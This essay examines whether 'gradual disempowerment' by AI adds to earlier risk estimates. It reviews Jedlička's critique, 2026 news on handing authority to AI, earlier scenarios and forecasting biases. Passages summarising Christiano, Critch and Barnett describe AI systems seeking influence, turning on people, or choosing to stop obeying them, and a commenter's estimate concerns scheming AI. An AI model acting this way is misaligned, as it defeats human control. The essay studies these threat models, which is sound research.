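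Davidson still found it puzzling that people would never manage to rein in AI systems that weren't seeking power. Such systems wouldn't resist, so people should be physically able to reverse course for much longer than they could after a takeover. Any resistance would have to come from people who profit from the systems or can no longer do without them.

Relying on a few leaders is risky, however, because they have a strong interest in keeping control and much less in sharing it. If they kept control in a third of the futures that make up the forecaster's 12%, but only for themselves, N would fall to 8%, the probability of power concentration would rise by four points, and the total would stay the same.

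### The feedback that gradual scenarios leave out

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička makes an argument that doesn't rely on leaders. He criticizes how Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, describe society as a whole. Both accounts include many feedback loops, but he says all of them make the danger worse. For example, lost wages weaken people's political influence, which makes it easier to automate more jobs. He finds no feedback in either account that counteracts the danger, such as layoffs provoking strikes that lead to protective rules, which then slow the layoffs.

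Jedlička thinks this omission comes from treating technology as the main actor and people as onlookers. People act on what they believe is happening, which may differ from what is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs matters politically, even when bad business decisions caused them. Opposition to AI could therefore begin well before people have lost much influence to it.

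Jedlička gives several examples of organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and American film writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did.

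These cases are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. Jedlička says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers won limits on AI, but the studios still needed writers. Strikes depend on employers needing the strikers, so they should work best early on and become weaker as AI replaces people. That is a reason not to wait as long as Davidson suggests.

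Efforts to reverse disempowerment would probably also face opposition. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their employees and suppliers, and everyone else whose living depends on the industry's growth. Their opponents would be people who know AI mainly through losing their jobs or their independence. People who grow attached to AI systems may also campaign for AI, and he cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others may come to resent systems that supervise them, because people tend to push back when something threatens their freedom to choose.

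Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, because countries start from different institutions. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. If full disempowerment had a 50% chance of happening in each of these three places, and the chances were independent, the chance of it happening in all three would be only 12.5%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a bloc that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals, as group B did in Krueger's model, and then have to copy them. Different institutions lower the risk most if that disadvantage is small or shrinks over time.

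Early choices may be hard to undo. In 1846, Parliament passed an act that set the width of railway track Britain would use, and changing it became very expensive once companies had built lines, stations and trains to fit. Jedlička uses such cases to show that politics can steer technology. They also suggest that a late response could fail, because a country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax system around AI may fully understand the problem and still be unable to afford to fix it.

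He calls his central idea the "social singularity". The technological singularity is a point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity would come when people's expectation of that point changed society enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before the technology arrived. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed people into preventing it. A forecaster should include such reactions in v, but shouldn't assume that other people's alarm will always be enough to prevent disempowerment.

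Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this. Jedlička acknowledges that they briefly consider revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. So the disagreement is partly about whether repression would work. Jedlička's historical cases can't settle that, because earlier governments needed human soldiers and police to put down revolts.

He doesn't claim that the thermostat will protect us. Events could follow the gradual scenario for years or decades before a revolution interrupted them with little apparent warning. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and make a society's course permanent. He also warns of survivorship bias, since our evidence that societies usually recover from disruptive technologies comes partly from living in ones that did. None of those societies faced anything more intelligent than people.

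Jedlička's critique addresses how likely the scenario is, but not whether it is new. A forecaster who accepts all of his argument would lower N, but still wouldn't know how much of N an earlier estimate had already included. They might also raise R, because Jedlička expects serious conflict where the gradual accounts expect calm. A government that defeated an uprising with AI would have concentrated power, and a war could push armies to hand decisions to AI sooner. The forecaster's estimate of gradual disempowerment might therefore fall without their overall estimate of catastrophe falling.

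### What people noticed in 2026

By late 2026, many people had noticed. In October, CBS News quoted a researcher who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates workplace robots, told CBS that it is his top worry and that he thinks many people feel powerless because solving it would take an effort from the whole of society (reported in Landymore, 2026, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*).

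Some people in the industry had noticed and given up. In a lecture at Harvard that month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share it because they think this future is inevitable, whether or not they think it good, and he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who saw permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as the only course left after superintelligence. He would have preferred another outcome, but he feared extinction more. One conversation is weak evidence of how common this view is, though Teslo reports that many people she met in San Francisco considered such a handover one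 of the better outcomes.

The dispute over handing authority to AI became public on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. The article relies on unnamed sources for its account of opinion inside Anthropic, and the executives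 criticizing the idea work for Anthropic's competitors.

Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

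Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but gradual disempowerment happens mostly as AI takes over tasks, which can occur without anyone deciding that AI should govern. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model. A company can give AI this much work while its chief executive sincerely opposes handing over control. Amodei did name points at which he thinks automation may have to slow or stop, including severe job disruption and AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision.

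Disempowerment may also become harder to notice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then know that they had lost influence but not which decision to reverse.

There is less to report about reversal. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September several AI executives supported a coordinated slowdown, though others in the industry objected. Amodei's plan included cooperation with authoritarian governments, but he acknowledged that getting China to take part would be hard. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI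 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want the labs to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each step up.

This supports Davidson's expectation that a small number of leaders would see the danger and start talking. But of these measures, the companies had committed only to access for evaluators, which helps outsiders monitor safety practices but doesn't return any decisions to people. Most people still have their jobs and votes, and nobody has yet had to take back control of an economy, so it would be unfair to conclude that reversal has failed. The events of 2026 should raise a forecaster's n a lot and v only slightly.

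Members of the public have tried more direct methods. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes how Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, helped organize a blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when police broke it up. She became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Wider opposition has focused on data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community, and 77% worried that data centers would raise the cost of electricity. Such opposition could slow AI down even if few opponents had heard of gradual disempowerment. In the invented country, though, campaigning on the same complaint won an election but didn't change policy.

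## Whether earlier estimates had already counted it

"Gradual Disempowerment" gave the risk its name in January 2025, but researchers had been describing similar scenarios since at least 2019. A forecaster who knew of those scenarios may have included the risk in their overall estimate of AI risk years before the paper appeared. If so, reading the paper should change that estimate very little, however likely they think gradual disempowerment is.

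### Earlier versions of the story

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* has two parts. The first is the "whimper" scenario that Davidson compared with his own. Companies and governments want safety and real control over resources, but they train AI systems to hit targets they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. The gap between the targets and what they want widens as AI gets better at hitting the targets. There is no single moment when the damage becomes irreversible. People may survive, but they lose most of their control to machines with much the same objectives as today's corporations and states. The second part describes an AI takeover, in which developers accidentally train AI systems that seek influence, and the systems turn on people once they are capable enough.

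Christiano's scenario is close to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI will follow bad incentives more effectively than people do, but the two differ mainly in their cause. Christiano's scenario happens because nobody knows how to train AI to pursue what people really want. In the 2025 paper, it happens because institutions stop needing people, which could occur even if that training problem were solved. A forecaster who had only Christiano's version in mind would probably lower their risk estimate if they heard that researchers had solved alignment, and Kulveit would say they had lowered it too far.

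In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published two stories about economies run by many AI systems. In "Production Web", companies automate their management because it helps them compete, and the automated companies trade more and more with each other. Eventually the people on their boards can't tell whether this activity is good for humans. Change comes faster in "Flash Economy", where several AI systems become superintelligent within months and each takes charge of an industry. In the first year many people get free housing and food. By the second year, any country that tries to slow down falls behind, and the factories are too well defended for opposition to matter. Both stories end with machines using up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

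"Production Web" is the early version closest to the paper's economic argument. It describes the same competitive pressure, also without a conspiracy, and explains more concretely than the paper does how people who had lost control might die. But the machines in both of Critch's stories aim to maximize production, a goal few people would endorse, so Davidson could reasonably count them as misaligned. Critch also says little in these stories about why a state might stop needing its citizens.

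Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, described a third version in 2023. In it, the share of output produced by AI and robots rises from 10% to almost 100% in one to ten years. People retire and hand real power to AI systems but keep their official titles. The systems are slightly misaligned but happy to work for people at first. The systems' values later drift, partly through competition and cultural change, until they decide to stop listening to people. Barnett thought this could happen "despite near-perfect alignment, and no deception".

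He put the probability below 50%, mainly because people could ask honest AI systems to predict the outcome and help prevent it. Greenblatt and Davidson later made the same argument against the paper. Someone replying to Barnett asked why values would drift at all if AI systems cared about staying aligned, since they could monitor each other for changes. The commenter acknowledged that fierce competition might lead everyone to skimp on monitoring, even though a rich society could easily afford it.

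In Barnett's scenario, people keep their titles but lose their power, like the British monarchs in Kulveit's example. Barnett's final step is closer to a takeover, however, because the AI systems choose to stop obeying, which Kulveit's scenario doesn't require.

Much of the 2025 scenario was therefore in print by the end of 2023. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment includes Christiano's essay and a taxonomy of AI risks by Critch and Stuart Russell. The paper mainly added a general explanation, that institutions serve people because they need people, and the argument that failures in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other.

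Some groups of forecasters had already absorbed more of this than others. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022 and 2023 and found that only 10.3% had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. AI safety researchers were much more likely to know the earlier stories, and one survey asked them about Christiano's directly.

### What safety researchers expected in 2020

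In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause people to go extinct or lose all influence.
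- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone intentionally misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Christiano's easy-to-measure scenario averaged 18%, even though respondents had to leave out cases in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred. So a typical safety researcher already attributed a noticeable part of AI risk to a slow loss of influence without a takeover, more than four years before the paper.

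*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the respondents' median estimate of the total risk was about 10%. Multiplying that total by the average shares gives 1.8 percentage points for the easy-to-measure scenario and 2.5 for "other". Using the median shares gives slightly over 1 point and 2 points. Both conversions are rough, because the shares and the total come from different summaries of the group, and individual estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

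A researcher with 2 points in "other" could have included the 1.5 points implied by Davidson's tenfold guess and kept the total at 10%, but not the 12% from the example of a slide that people fail to notice or reverse. Even the 2 points may not all have been available, because "other" already covered different scenarios. Most of the ones that respondents wrote in had no public description at the time, but at least a few were variations on the takeover stories.

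A gradual shift of power to a small elite is even harder to classify. The survey's misuse category required intentional misuse, which seems to rule out an elite that forms by accident. Yet *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the same category as including billionaires who use AI to get richer and end up as a permanent oligarchy. Respondents who expected that outcome could have recorded it under different categories, or left it out because they saw no misuse in it.

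Respondents also disagreed far more than the typical answers suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Somebody who gave the easy-to-measure scenario 2% may have had much more to learn from the 2025 paper than somebody who gave it 70%.

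Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single dominant AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that these respondents might have come to consider other scenarios more likely, without necessarily finding the original argument less plausible. In that case, their estimate of the total risk might not have changed, but the published results don't show whether it did.

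### What the published figures cover

Some estimates exclude gradual disempowerment by definition. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
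2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways (65%).
5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He has said he meant the analysis to cover slow and fast AI progress, and one AI system or many, as long as misaligned systems seek power and this causes the catastrophe. The fourth step therefore excludes any future in which no AI seeks power, even if people lose all their influence. Anyone who used the 5% as their total for AI risk would have to add the whole probability that people lose their influence without any AI seeking power.

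Gradual disempowerment could also change Carlsmith's estimate. If people had already lost much of their ability to resist when an AI system sought power, the fifth probability he multiplies might be 50% instead of 40%. The product would then rise from 5.1% to 6.4%, even if AI systems were no more likely to seek power.

Other estimates use broader definitions, as the table shows. The figures for extinction by 2100 come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite.

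| Estimate | What it covers | Typical answer | Does it include gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% | Only if AI systems seek power |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Only if people die out |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | Existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided | About 10% | Yes, if it ruins humanity's future |
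| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | 5% | Yes, if it is permanent and severe |

The term "p(doom)" is ambiguous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people use it for extinction and others for existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Barnett, for example, gave a probability in the single digits if "doom" meant that AI systems suddenly took over and quickly killed everyone, and a higher one if it meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Someone who saw only the first figure might think he had overlooked a scenario he had described himself.

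Even people answering the same question can interpret it differently. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. One respondent didn't count futures in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

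A broad definition also doesn't show that respondents thought of everything it covered. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 researchers a list of eleven worrying scenarios. One was that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless, and 47% considered it a substantial or extreme concern. These researchers had therefore considered at least one ingredient of gradual disempowerment before the paper existed, but the list had supplied it. Only 115 of them, about 9%, added a scenario of their own. Others may have had one in mind and not made the effort to write it in, but experiments on other subjects suggest that people often overlook what a list leaves out.

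### Why "other" may have been too small

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 by showing people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches, for a car that won't start. They asked how often each branch would be to blame. One group saw six named branches and "all other problems", and gave the latter 7.8%. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

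The missing probability went to the causes still on the diagram. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Even experienced mechanics gave "other" about 22% when it should have had about 44%, although they knew that cars have ignition systems.

If forecasters underestimated unlisted possibilities as much as the first experiment's participants did, their "other" category would hold only about 30% of the probability that belonged there. Someone who gave 2% to unnamed AI catastrophes would have given those catastrophes 6.7% if they had seen them all listed. Nobody has shown that the same proportion applies to AI, and a forecaster who spends weeks on an estimate may do better than someone filling in a questionnaire about cars.

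The experiment also doesn't imply that estimates of the total risk were too low. Participants knew that the car wouldn't start, so leaving out some causes could only make the others look more likely. The 2020 survey similarly asked people to assume that a catastrophe had happened. If respondents overlooked gradual disempowerment, they probably assigned too much probability to takeover or war, and correcting this would leave the total unchanged. The total would be too low only if the forecaster had added up separate routes to catastrophe and treated every other outcome as safe.

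Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains such results more generally. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Naming the parts of a category brings more of the evidence for it to mind, so its support usually rises. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

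Suppose the forecaster with a 17% total starts with 17 units of support for catastrophe and 83 for no catastrophe. Of the 17 units, 2 are for "other". After reading the paper, they replace those 2 units with 3 for gradual disempowerment and 1.5 for anything else. Support for catastrophe is now 19.5, so the total becomes 19.5 / 102.5, or 19%.

But the forecaster has described only one side in more detail. They could also list ways people might avoid catastrophe, such as a treaty, a wave of strikes, or honest AI advisers who warn leaders in time. If this raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 83 to 95, the total for catastrophe would fall back to 17%. Support theory explains why the estimate moved in each case, but it doesn't show which figure is better.

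### How detail can inflate an estimate

A good story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Their typical estimate was 0.47%, even though an invasion was only one of the things that could have led to a suspension. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

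Something similar may have happened with AI risk. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked some machine learning researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though that event is narrower. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise or come from people judging how likely an event is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

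Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when about 150 people answered each question. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 with much larger groups, though the gap was modest, with 51% giving at least a 10% chance to the narrower event and 47% to the broader one. They also cite a more extreme case, in which ordinary college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other rare events and their odds.

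The story of the invented country could have this effect, because each step seems to follow from the one before. Yet if the story has six steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, it has only a 26% chance of happening as told. Gradual disempowerment could still be likely, because people could lose their influence in many other ways. A forecaster who goes by how believable the story feels may misjudge the chances of both the story and gradual disempowerment in general.

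In the car experiment, adding detail to the branches made little difference, but when one branch was split into two, people gave the two together a larger share than the original. So a forecaster who lists economic, cultural and political disempowerment separately should expect a higher total than one who lists them together. Forecasters can check for this effect by making both estimates, and by dividing the safe futures just as finely.

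The same person may have given the scenario too low a probability before January 2025, because it wasn't on their list, and too high a probability after reading a long paper about it. Their estimate would then have risen by more than they had originally missed.

### Estimates since the paper

Few people have published a separate probability for gradual disempowerment, even since it got a name. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not" without a change of course. He said this might happen quickly through rogue AI or more slowly, as in the gradual disempowerment paper he co-wrote, but he didn't give a separate probability for each.

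The commenter whose 40% covered both gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration came closer, but didn't divide the figure either, or say what it would have been in 2024. The same commenter put the chance of takeover by scheming AI, meaning AI that secretly works against its makers, at 20% before allowing for precautions and 10% after. 80,000 Hours gives no figure and is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is. It mentions the overlap with power-seeking AI and unsettled questions about whether digital minds matter morally.

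A tool from 2026 shows how easily a risk estimate can leave out gradual disempowerment as a category. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tree of possible AI catastrophes that a team built at AI Safety Camp, a research program. Users enter their own probabilities, and the tree calculates a total. The introduction names gradual disempowerment as one of the threats that people disagree about, but the basic tree has no branch for it. The tree first separates futures in which AI makes the danger worse from those in which it doesn't. It then separates cases where most of the danger comes from one AI system from cases where it comes from several, and divides only the single-system branch further.

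Gradual disempowerment would normally fall under several-system futures, alongside takeovers by groups of AI systems, so a user can include it in the total without estimating it separately. In one of Herrington's examples, a user raises the chance of catastrophe in several-system futures from 10% to 15%, and the total rises by 2.2 percentage points. The user must therefore have given such futures a 44% probability (0.44 × 5 = 2.2). If the user made this change because of reading about gradual disempowerment, it would account for the 2.2-point rise, but the rise would appear in the tree only as greater danger from several AI systems.

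Before building the tree, the team had assumed that any catastrophe AI caused would be intentional, and hadn't thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned systems making mistakes. Once they added a branch for that possibility, they considered it significantly more likely. These AI risk researchers had found a gap in their own list, but it wasn't gradual disempowerment, and Herrington doesn't report whether their totals changed.

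### A survey that could answer the question

The direct way to find out whether earlier estimates had counted gradual disempowerment would be to compare the same people's estimates from before and after January 2025, but no published survey appears to do this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, but all the rounds took place in late 2025.

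The best starting point may be a survey of 1,580 researchers from December 2024, the month before the paper. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* cites a 2026 report on it by AI Impacts, which could ask the same researchers again. AI Impacts tried something similar in 2022, when it recontacted people who had answered surveys in 2016 and 2019 to compare their answers over time.

A second round of the survey would be hard to interpret, because AI has advanced greatly since December 2024. A researcher whose estimate had doubled might have been reacting to new AI systems rather than to the idea of gradual disempowerment. To separate these causes, the survey would have to give people something to read about the idea and measure their estimates immediately before and after.

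Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Across 89 matched respondents, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

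We would expect this pattern if the experts had already counted the arguments they heard. But ten people is a very small sample, and the experts may just have been harder to persuade. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The dispute over gradual disempowerment is also often about one or two points, and the survey's answer ranges were too wide to show changes that small. Moving up one range in the middle meant a jump of 20 points.

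A better survey would recruit people who hadn't read about gradual disempowerment and ask them for exact probabilities of takeover, power concentration, other AI catastrophes and no catastrophe. It would also ask them to write down what they had in mind for "other" and "no catastrophe". They have to answer before reading about gradual disempowerment, because afterwards they may sincerely believe they had already thought of it.

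The survey would then randomly assign people to read one of three texts of similar length and detail. The first would describe gradual disempowerment, the second a familiar AI takeover, and the third how people might notice a loss of influence and reverse it. Everyone would give their probabilities again, with a separate line for gradual disempowerment outside the older routes. If the first two texts raised the total equally, the increase would probably come from reading any vivid account of disaster. If the first raised it more, the new scenario would be adding something to people's estimates, and the answers about "other" would help show how much of it they had already counted. The third text would show how far estimates move when people read about safe futures in the same detail. Asking again three months later would show which changes last.

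Such a survey would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, each group needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in their estimates. If σ were 10 points and δ were 2, each group would need 400 people and the whole survey 1,200. That is about three quarters of the researchers who answered in December 2024, and only 15% to 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 and 2023 replied. The survey would almost certainly need new participants as well, whose estimates from before the paper nobody recorded.
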